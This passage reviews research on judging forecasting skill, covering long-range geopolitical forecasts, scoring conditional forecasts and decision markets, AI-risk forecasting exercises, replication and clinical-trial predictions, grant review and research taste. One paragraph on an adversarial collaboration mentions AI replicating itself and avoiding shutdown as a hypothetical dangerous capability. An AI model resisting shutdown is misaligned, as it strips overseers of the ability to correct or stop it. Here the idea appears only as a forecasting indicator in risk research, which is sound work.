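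Forecast errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time on borders as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy decays more slowly where expertise gives an early advantage, but they compared only two topics. Part of the difference also comes from how often the events happened. Over 25 years, 23% of the border questions resolved "yes", against 12% of the nuclear ones. A forecaster who gave exactly those rates every time would have an error score of 0.17 on borders and 0.10 on nuclear weapons, so errors could grow more on borders. The discrimination scores don't have this problem, and they also fell faster on borders.

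The specialists' advantage depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries on the list that went nuclear. Specialists gave them average 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from generalists. Squaring the gaps between these averages and the outcomes suggests that the three countries account for about three quarters of the specialists' lead. The study's significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, though Pakistan alone appears in six of them. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 implies.

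The researchers tested how much the result depended on how history turned out. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' edge would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built one too, the edge would have shrunk but not disappeared. The specialists' edge in forecasting nuclear war depended more on events. In 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. The specialists' Brier score was better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear weapon had been used in combat before 2007, their score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

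The study also looked at whether people's probabilities rose sensibly over longer periods. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 19% chance over ten years and a 41% chance over 25. Most people raised their estimates too little. Nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures, which the researchers take as a sign that coherent reasoning goes with accuracy. But in the study's regression, specialists' estimates were not significantly closer than other people's (p = 0.31).

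The researchers acknowledge the study's faults. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters had about a minute per country. The scale had no options between 0 and 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the period turned out to be calm. They conclude that the study shows long-range skill is possible but not how common it is.

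### The exchange with critics

Three specialists in world politics published commentaries that warned against sweeping claims. Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Nuclear weapons fit this description because a state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build them. Border changes have too many different causes.

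Etel Solingen offered an explanation for the generalists' errors. Many scholars at the time assumed that states would seek their own bomb whenever they faced a nuclear-armed rival. Generalists who assumed this would overrate rich or threatened countries that never built one. The data partly support this explanation, since generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, but not to Germany or Iran.

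Paul Poast questioned the value of probabilities on their own. Policymakers want to know how the chance of a nuclear Iran would change if the United States eased or tightened its sanctions. Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasting research falls far short of what policymakers need.

They also admit that the nuclear result could be a fluke, because with enough comparisons specialists are bound to win some. They propose a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049, in which some generalists would get a checklist of the questions specialists ask. If the checklist closed the gap, much of the specialists' advantage would be knowledge that an organization could give to other people.

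Treisman's account is the most useful part of the exchange for technology. It implies that specialists should beat generalists at forecasting things that follow fairly regular patterns, such as the cost of a manufactured component, but not at forecasting whether consumers will adopt a new product. Nobody has tested this over a 25-year period. The simple cost models that beat energy experts suggest that some patterns may be so regular that expertise adds nothing.

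### What a long-range record says about one person

Because of their design, most of the retrospective studies can't show who is a good forecaster. Mullins scored documents from institutions, so a correct NASA forecast doesn't show which of its engineers was right. Luu and Karnofsky scored named people, but those people chose their own subjects and dates instead of answering the same questions.

Tetlock's long-range questions come closest to a fair test of individuals, but there are far too few of them. For a person who answered all 61 questions in 1997, only 11 of the events happened over the next 25 years, and several of those followed from the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. With so few independent events, a person's rank could easily be due to luck. Even so, nobody's forecasts over all the periods beat the best statistical combination of everyone's forecasts, though a few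 people beat it on the 5-year or 25-year questions alone.

A single impressive long-range prediction is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A complete list of someone's dated predictions, including the failures, is better evidence, and a low hit rate on such a list is a reason to distrust their reputation. A high hit rate is less informative unless the predictions were surprising when made and other people forecast the same questions, so that their results can be compared.

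The length of a career limits how much better this evidence can get. Someone who begins making ten-year forecasts at 30 sees the first results at 40, and by 60 has results from only three separate decades. Making more forecasts in each decade helps only a little, since one unexpected advance can decide many of them together. An organization that wants to choose people for long-range foresight has to judge them before most of their forecasts resolve.

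## Scoring conditional forecasts and questions that have not resolved

An organization can get earlier evidence about long-range forecasters by asking what will happen if a nearer event occurs. For example, it could ask, "If a pilot plant for sodium-ion batteries opens by 2028, will the cells sell for less than $50 per kilowatt-hour by 2031?" It can also ask people to predict each other's forecasts, and score those predictions the same day.

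### Scoring a forecast only if its condition occurs

The simplest way to score a conditional forecast is to treat it as a bet that is off unless the condition occurs. For example, if forecasters predict a price conditional on a pilot plant opening, the organizer applies a proper scoring rule only if the plant opens. Because the score counts only in that case, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they would hold if the plant opened.

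The log score shows how this fits with ordinary scoring. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that X and Y both happen is the chance of X times the chance of Y given X. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(X and Y) = −ln P(X) − ln P(Y given X)

The score for a joint forecast therefore splits exactly into a part for the condition and a part for the conditional forecast. (The Brier score of a joint forecast doesn't split this way, so organizers who use it have to score the two parts separately.) Suppose the plant opens and the price does fall below $50:

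| Forecaster | Chance that the plant opens | Chance of the low price if it opens | Score for the condition | Score for the conditional forecast | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 20% | 70% | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.97 |
| Kira | 60% | 30% | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.71 |

Kira has the better joint score, but Jan better predicted what the plant would lead to. An organization that plans to build the plant itself should give more weight to Jan's forecast.

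However, this method produces few scores. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, 100 conditional questions yield about 10 scores, and the number could easily be 5 or 15 by chance. Detecting a ten-point error takes about 400 scored questions with probabilities near 50%, by the formula in the section on skill and luck, so it would take about 4,000 conditional questions of this kind. Organizers can get more scores per question by choosing conditions with a roughly even chance of being met. They can also ask for the probability of Y both if X happens and if it doesn't. Every question then yields a score, though forecasts for the unlikely case still get one only a tenth of the time.

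### When the forecast affects the decision

This method assumes that forecasters can't influence whether the condition occurs. The assumption fails when the condition is a decision that depends on the forecasts, such as which project to fund.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In a research-funding version, project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 25% chance. The funder picks the project with the higher forecast and scores the forecaster on that project alone. An honest forecaster sends the money to A and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the money goes to B and the expected score improves to 0.19.

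The forecaster gains by steering the funder to the project with the more predictable result. The lie about A does not lower the forecaster's score, because nobody finds out how A would have done. This is a serious problem for judging foresight, because the most predictable project is often one that will almost certainly fail.

Prediction markets have the same weakness. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run one market for each option and void the markets for the options not chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The market pays traders for improving on the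 previous forecast. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast has not changed. If the expert instead corrects the solar forecast but says that wind has no chance, the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction, and the company chooses solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes more generally that void markets have no financial effect on traders, so a manipulation that voids a market costs the trader nothing.

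### Random choice and weighted scores

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts alone determine the choice. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving some of the choice to chance. The decision maker gives every option a known probability above zero, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and divides the score by the chosen option's probability.

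For example, the funder could give the project with the higher forecast a 90% chance of funding and the other a 10% chance. The funder then divides the funded project's score by its chance of selection, which multiplies the score by ten if the funder picks the less likely project. This makes forecasters' expected total score the same as if the funder had carried out and scored both projects. The table shows how this affects the lie about project A.

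| Forecast for A | Expected Brier score when the higher forecast always wins | Expected weighted score when the choice is random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 20% (dishonest) | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Lower scores are better, so the lie now worsens the forecaster's score. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will study everything if any question might be marked and if the mark counts for more when that question was unlikely to be chosen.

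This method requires the decision maker to sometimes choose the option that looks worse. With a 90% chance of choosing A and a 10% chance of choosing B, the chance of a successful project falls from 50% to 47.5%. Moving the probability of choosing the better-looking option closer to 100% can make this loss as small as the decision maker likes, but the weights on the rare scores then become enormous. Weighting also adds no evidence, so measuring a forecaster's skill on an option chosen a tenth of the time still takes about ten times as many questions. The method is most practical for proposals near the funding cut-off, where a random choice does little harm because the funder has no strong preference.

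A funder who won't choose at random can pay the forecaster according to the result of the chosen project. Forecasters then want the best project to be chosen, but some dishonest forecasts would lead to the same choice as honest ones. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy on the chosen project gives forecasters a reason to be honest about that project, as long as the bonus is smaller than the gap in value between the options. In the example, if success is worth one point and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier score, the honest forecaster expects 0.65 points and the dishonest one 0.41. This is a sensible way to pay an adviser, but it measures foresight poorly because most of the payment depends on whether the project succeeds.

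Forecasters may also care which option wins, perhaps because a friend runs one of the projects. Boutilier (2012) proposes compensation rules that offset what an expert would gain or lose from the decision, but using them requires knowing how much the expert cares. If the only aim is to measure skill, it is easier to keep forecasts sealed until after the decision. Forecasters then can't steer the choice, and scoring only the chosen project is proper again.

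Even sealed forecasts need a well-chosen condition if people read them later. A published forecast of rising Covid-19 cases could lead to social distancing that prevents the rise and so makes the forecast wrong. Forecasting cases both with and without distancing avoids this problem, but Boeken and colleagues prove that the approach is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition. A pessimistic forecast that discouraged a project's team after the project was funded would not meet this requirement.

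### A conditional probability is not an effect

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a decision maker. Suppose half of a funder's proposals are strong, with a 60% chance of success if funded, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The review committee can usually tell them apart, so 90% of the projects it funds are strong. The right answer to "How likely is a project to succeed if it gets funding?" is then 56%, but a proposal funded at random would have only a 40% chance. The conditional forecast is higher because it reflects the committee's ability to pick strong proposals.

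The same problem arises in the policy questions that Paul Poast wanted forecasters to answer, such as how easing sanctions would change the chance of a nuclear Iran. The United States is more likely to ease sanctions if Iran is already cooperating. A low probability of an Iranian bomb given eased sanctions might therefore reflect that cooperation rather than any effect of the easing. Scoring can't correct this, because a proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for taking the cooperation into account.

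Choosing projects at random removes the difference, because funding then doesn't depend on a project's quality. This is another reason to use the method of Chen and colleagues where possible. Otherwise, an employer should treat conditional forecasts as evidence of how well someone understands which events go together, not of how well they can predict the results of a decision.

### Indicators for disagreements about the distant future

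Conditional forecasts can also connect a question that resolves soon to one that won't resolve for decades. If two people disagree about an outcome in 2100, an organizer can look for an event in the next few years that would change their minds.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for the Forecasting Research Institute of finding earlier events that would change a long-range forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, meaning a population below 5,000, before 2100. Participants named plausible events that would greatly change their estimates, and the researchers turned these into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen.

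The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. An event that would change someone's mind completely has little value if they are almost sure it won't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. They think there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and they would raise it to 29.7% if the event didn't happen. These estimates are consistent with their current forecast because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Under the log score, this person expects a penalty of 0.562 now and 0.533 once they know whether the event happened. Knowing the final outcome would reduce the penalty to zero, so learning whether the event happened is worth about 5% as much as learning the final outcome.

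McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Their most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, was 6.3% as informative as knowing the final answer, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

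These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters, who answered many of the questions very quickly. They also measure what forecasters expect to find informative, so someone with a mistaken idea of what leads to catastrophe will choose the wrong indicators and rate them highly. By 2030, organizers will be able to check whether the earliest events happened and whether people changed their minds as they had said they would, but they won't know until much later whether people were right to do so. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which lets the public forecast four of the indicators and the final question, has an end date in July 2100.

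The institute's adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, shows how little one indicator can do to settle a disagreement. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public attention to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

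One of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The institute observes that if a single question could greatly reduce a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The groups disagreed mostly about later events. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

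The groups' forecasts for 2030 will show which group better understood the near future, but by their own estimates this should barely change anyone's view of 2100. If the sceptics win, it will also be unclear whether forecasting skill or a general expectation of slow change was responsible, since most of them had both. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently. A shared list of indicators could therefore miss whatever one person's forecast depends on.

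### Scoring people against each other's forecasts

Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought that knowing whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. Some researchers go further and use other people's forecasts in place of the outcome.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the paper opens with an argument against conditional prediction markets and covers long-run, conditional and counterfactual questions. Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome, so organizers can use it to score forecasts about decisions that nobody ends up taking.

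In the version Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022, organizers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If each team expects the other to look for the truth, its best prediction of the other's median is its own best estimate. But both teams would also get perfect scores if they agreed to always answer 50%, so organizers have to prevent collusion and discourage lazy guessing. Teams get their scores within days, even on questions about events 25 years away. Karger and colleagues recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which they call shadowing.

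The 2021 paper tested the method on questions with objective answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. This is good evidence that people who predict each other's forecasts still try to find the truth. It doesn't show that their long-range forecasts are accurate, because both teams could share a mistaken belief.

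Intersubjective accuracy is a simpler measure. It scores a person's own forecasts by their closeness to the crowd's. Himmelstein and colleagues illustrate it with a question about when a student will finish a dissertation. The student says there is a 15% chance of finishing before the end of 2022 and an 85% chance of finishing later. On the scale that adds the squared errors for both outcomes, an early finish would give a Brier score of 1.445 and a late one 0.045. A crowd of experts puts the chances at 25% and 75%. Weighting the two scores by the crowd's probabilities gives:

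0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

The student should expect this score if the crowd is right. Agreeing exactly with the crowd would have given 0.375, so the ten-point disagreement made the expected score 0.02 worse.

Himmelstein and colleagues tested this score in an online study with 12 questions on economics, politics and Covid-19, including who would win the 2020 US presidential election. The main analysis covers 175 people who gave forecasts in five rounds, about three weeks apart. Their average expected scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual Brier scores. The researchers also split 11 of the questions into two sets in all 462 possible ways. A person's expected score on one set predicted their accuracy on the other almost as well as their actual score on the first set did. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes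 that the scores are valid and reliable. The researchers also found that asking people to predict what others believe can produce honest answers.

The researchers then used the scores to choose people. Forecasters with the best expected scores in earlier rounds were roughly as accurate on their own as the average of a much larger group. The same person came first every time, so the researchers checked for luck by picking at random from the top 50, and the benefit remained. It came mainly from avoiding forecasters who make large errors. The scores didn't make the crowd more accurate.

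### A forecast of opinions mistaken for a probability

In late 2025, a dispute about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel showed how easily people confuse forecasts of opinions with forecasts of events. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description was the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

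The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that a person's probability of an outcome is different from their forecast of the share of the panel that will choose it. Suppose someone believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise, because some panellists will misjudge. If the organizers score squared errors, as they do here, the person's best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If they scored absolute errors, it would be 20%. The expected vote equals the person's own probability only under special assumptions, such as that the whole panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and nobody will otherwise.

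The institute corrected the wording but defended the question. People might disagree in 2030 about whether progress had been rapid, and a vote gives researchers something definite to score. Ezra Karger, a researcher there, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Both arguments are reasonable, but what respondents meant is still unclear. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with their own probability of rapid progress, so the 23% mixes two kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

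titotal suggests asking people for their own probability first, then for the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if they turned out to be right. Only the last two can be scored, but together the answers would separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel.

### The forecaster who disagrees with the crowd and is right

Scoring people against the crowd penalizes those who are right when the crowd is wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put a 2.3% chance on the gold-level result that AI went on to achieve at the Mathematical Olympiad. Measured against their forecast, someone who had said 40% would have had an expected Brier score of 0.16, and someone who agreed with them would have had 0.02 (lower is better). Once the result was known, the scores would have been 0.36 and 0.95, so scoring against the crowd would have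 ranked the two in the wrong order for three years.

This doesn't make the method useless. It gives the better expected score to whichever of two people is closer to the crowd's probability, while the better forecaster is the one closer to the true probability. It therefore ranks them wrongly only when the midpoint between their forecasts lies between the crowd's probability and the true one. Suppose the crowd's probability is 30% and the true probability is 40%. If two people forecast 45% and 80%, their midpoint is 62.5%, and the method correctly ranks the 45% forecast higher. If they forecast 31% and 41%, their midpoint is 36%, and the method wrongly ranks the 31% forecast higher.

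The method therefore works well when people differ from each other much more than the crowd differs from the truth. This explains why it is good at removing people who make large errors, as Himmelstein and colleagues found, and why it would be poor at ranking the best forecasters. The crowd's error is usually small on questions about next month's unemployment rate, but it could be very large on questions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, where every expert may be relying on the same assumption.

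The choice of crowd also affects the score. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts to forecast when computer systems capable of subjective experience would first exist, and how their peers would answer. The median participant gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. There is no agreed test for whether a computer has experiences, so the forecasts of peers' answers may be the only ones that can be scored. But Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important, so a participant could score well by guessing what kind of person the researchers had invited.

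Karger and colleagues accept that intersubjective measures are imperfect substitutes, and recommend trusting them only where they have proved useful, for example by predicting outcomes that researchers can check. An organization looking for technical foresight could apply this advice by asking people for both their own forecast and a prediction of everyone else's. If someone says 40% when others say 2%, and correctly predicted the 2%, they know the consensus and reject it, but if they expected others to agree with them, they may simply be uninformed. The organization still wouldn't know whether the dissenter is right, but it would know which forecasts to check when the questions resolve.

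Large disagreements also take the fewest questions to check. If a dissenter's probabilities are correct and the crowd's are typically 30 points off, the expected gap between their Brier scores reaches two standard deviations after about 45 independent questions with probabilities near 50%. A ten-point disagreement takes 400 questions.

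## Whether researchers can predict which experiments and projects succeed

Conditional questions and crowd scores speed up feedback on forecasts. Predictions about experiments can get quick feedback without them, because someone can run the study and settle the question within months. Predicting experimental results is also the form of foresight closest to a researcher's daily work. Several groups have measured how well people do it, mostly in psychology, economics and medicine.

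### Predicting the result of one experiment

DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) compares individual forecasters in the most detail. The researchers paid 9,861 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different motives, such as a cash bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. Forecasters learned the average score for three versions, which paid no bonus, 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points, and predicted the average for the other 15. The forecasters included 208 academics, 147 doctoral students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers.

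Individual academics missed by an average of 169 points per version. Averaging all their forecasts cut the error to 94 points, about 5% of a typical score, and combining the forecasts of just five academics cut it to 114. No form of expertise improved accuracy, not even having published on the relevant topic. The academics had predicted that the 15 most cited of them would do better than the rest and that doctoral students would do worse, but neither was true.

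The academics had smaller errors than the undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. But they were no better at ranking the 15 versions by effectiveness, which is what someone choosing between options needs. In nearly every group, a typical person's ranking correlated at about 0.4 with the true ranking. The online workers' average forecast ranked the versions better than the academics' did (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83). The online workers had guessed too low across the board, which increased their errors but didn't change their ranking.

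Forecasters' accuracy on one version of the experiment did predict their accuracy on the others. That version paid 4 cents per 100 points, so a careful forecaster could estimate its result from the 1-cent and 10-cent scores. Forecasters who came 100 points closer on it also came closer on the other versions, by about 10 points for academics, 24 for students and 31 for online workers. Accuracy on other groups of questions was nearly always a useful predictor too.

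DellaVigna and Pope combined this one answer with people's confidence and the time they took to pick the most promising fifth of each group. The chosen students beat the average academic by 15%. Groups of 20 chosen online workers had an average error of 81 points, compared with 101 for groups of 20 academics. Choosing among the academics improved accuracy little or not at all.

This is probably because the academics included few poor forecasters to remove. DellaVigna and Pope estimate that 89% of academics, but only 32% of online workers, belong to a nearly unbiased type, while the rest are much noisier and guess about 190 points too low on average. Accuracy on the 4-cent question was also less predictive of how well people ranked the versions. Much of the lasting difference between people was therefore a general tendency to guess low. An employer could correct this tendency, and it doesn't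 matter for choosing the best option.

DellaVigna and Pope later asked experts how well the results would hold up with different kinds of people and a different task (*Stability of Experimental Results*, 2022). Assuming that nothing would change was an excellent forecast, and the experts' predictions weren't very informative.

### Which published findings replicate

Researchers also have to judge which of other people's results to build on. In a replication, a new team repeats a study, usually with more participants. The replication typically counts as successful if the effect is statistically significant in the original direction. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. Participants gave probabilities in a survey, then traded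 contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated. The markets were right for 73% of the findings, counting a final price of 50% or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

The table compares this with other studies. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) tests beginners against people with more experience evaluating social science. It also reviews earlier work, including the studies of laypeople and of new settings. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues) reports the human forecasts from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

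| Forecasters and method | Outcomes scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, markets | 103 | 73% |
| The same researchers, surveys | 103 | 66% |
| Laypeople with a short description of each study | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople also told how strong the statistical evidence was | 27 | 67% |
| SCORE, markets | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE, structured group discussion | 37 | 68% |
| Covid-19 claims, experienced groups | 29 | 61% |
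| Covid-19 claims, beginner groups | 29 | 69% |
| Tests of established theories in new settings, markets and surveys | 22 | 50% |

The studies used different findings, so small differences between rows mean little. The beginners' lead over the experienced groups is only two or three claims. But these results don't suggest that experience helps much. The improvement among laypeople suggests that part of the skill is noticing weak statistical evidence. Gordon and colleagues also found that the original studies' p-values were related to whether the findings replicated.

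Most of these figures describe crowds. Gordon and colleagues' surveys collected about 72 answers per finding, and averaging removes most individual mistakes. The results are good evidence that researchers collectively know something about which findings are sound, but they can't show whether some researchers reliably know more than others. The community was also too optimistic, with an average market price of 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated.

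The last row is the most relevant to new research because it covers tests that nobody had run before. The forecasters did no better than chance on these. With only 22 tests, their real accuracy could have been as high as about 70%, but this is still a reason not to assume that someone who can spot an unreliable published finding can also predict the result of a new test.

Anyone selecting people for this skill should also compare them with software. In SCORE, three automated methods did not consistently predict replication, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The centre then ran a public contest. No team beat a constant forecast of 50% in the first round, which had 132 claims, but all 15 teams did in the second, which had 130. In the third round, which had 41 claims from health research, only 8 of 15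 did, and the centre counted only each team's best model, which makes every team's results look better.

### Researchers forecasting their own field and their own trials

Specialists seem too optimistic about work close to their own. Jonathan Kimmelman, a biomedical ethicist at McGill University, has tested this by studying predictions about cancer experiments and clinical trials.

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to predict the results of replications of experiments in mice. The experts gave an average probability of about 75% that a replication would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five completed replications did. The experts' average Brier score, including their forecasts of effect sizes, was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they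 would have scored by always saying 50%.

Researchers whose papers had been cited more did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.15 between accuracy and the h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Forecasters did worse on studies in their own specialty (0.44 against 0.38), and more confident forecasters were less accurate on average. Because every replication failed, someone who gave every study a 0% chance of replicating would have scored perfectly without being able to tell a good experiment from a bad one. The study therefore shows that the field was overoptimistic, but it can't show who had the best judgement.

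Clinical trials are a fairer test because some succeed and some fail. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied with forecasts for their own trial. Discrimination in the table means the same as it does for Tetlock's long-range forecasts, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

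| Forecast | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main result will favour the treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| The trial will recruit as many patients as planned | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| The trial will finish on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The trial leaders were overoptimistic about everything they forecast, but they knew something about which treatments would work. Removing the calibration error from their Brier score on the main result would improve it from 0.25 to about 0.19, whereas always forecasting the actual success rate would have scored 0.25. On finishing dates, the same correction gives 0.114, barely better than the 0.116 from always forecasting the actual rate of finishing on time. These corrections use the outcomes themselves, so a funder correcting forecasts in advance would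 gain less.

Each leader forecast only one trial, so the data can't show whether some of them have better judgement than others. Differences between trials may matter as much as differences between people. For example, a late-stage trial of a drug that has already worked in hundreds of patients is easier to predict than an early one.

### Peer review scores and later output

Funding agencies in effect run a large forecasting exercise. Panels of scientists score applications, the agencies fund the highest-scoring ones, and the resulting papers show how the projects turned out.

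Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 project grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded from 1980 to 2008. Among these grants, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. This held after controlling for applicants' earlier publications, grants, institutions and career stage, so the panels weren't just rewarding reputation.

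Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with peer review percentile scores in the best 20%, because the NIH was by then funding as few as one application in ten. They found that scores within that range were a poor guide to a grant's later output.

The two findings are compatible. With more than 100,000 grants, even a weak relationship is easy to detect, and a relationship that is useful on average may still be too weak to decide between two strong applications. The relationship is weaker still among the best applications alone, just as short tests predict less well in a strong pool. If scores and later output follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 across all applications falls to about 0.20 among the top fifth and 0.18 among the top tenth. Panels could therefore be fairly good at rejecting weak applications while appearing almost useless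 at ranking the ones they fund.

Nobody can check the first half of that claim from these data, because most of the rejected projects never received the agency's money. Officials may also fund some poorly scored applications because they see promise that the panel missed. Those grants would then do better than other applications with similar scores, which would make the scores look less informative than they are.

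Even a strong result would apply to panels rather than individual reviewers, because a panel's score averages several reviewers' opinions. Citations also reflect visibility, as discussed earlier. Testing whether some reviewers foresee better than others would require their individual scores, recorded before discussion, on many of the same applications.

### How early success can pass for foresight

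A person's record of successful projects is imperfect evidence of foresight, because success also changes which projects they get later. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, are a well-documented example because every investment has a date and an outcome.

*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) found that each additional company that went public among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of public offerings up to 8% higher on its later investments, though the effect faded with time. This persistence is weak evidence of a lasting ability to pick winners, because much of the early success came from investing in the right places and industries at the right time, and firms that had done so once were no better at doing it again.

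Early success led firms to invest in later funding rounds and alongside larger groups of investors. The researchers conclude that this success probably gave firms access to better deals. Suppose two investors have identical judgement, but one had a lucky start and now sees companies with a 25% chance of going public, while the other sees companies with a 20% chance. After 100 more investments each, the lucky investor should have had about five more companies go public. This lead will seem to confirm a reputation for good judgement, even though it came from the better deals that reputation attracted.

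Research careers probably work in a similar way. A scientist with an early discovery attracts stronger students, more money and earlier access to other people's data, all of which make the next project more likely to succeed. Venture capital is only an analogy, and its investors also help run the companies they choose. Still, the advantage that early success brings is a good reason to prefer forecasts on shared questions to a list of past successes, because people answering the same question have the same opportunity to be right.

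### Attempts to measure research taste

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure research taste directly, mainly to find out whether AI systems have it. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues divide it into strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it).

Tactical taste is easier to score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for eight machine-learning tasks. The experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI system wrote and ran the code. Everyone had 40 hours on one powerful chip. AI models did the same job under the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each needed to match the best expert. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15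 to 4.37).

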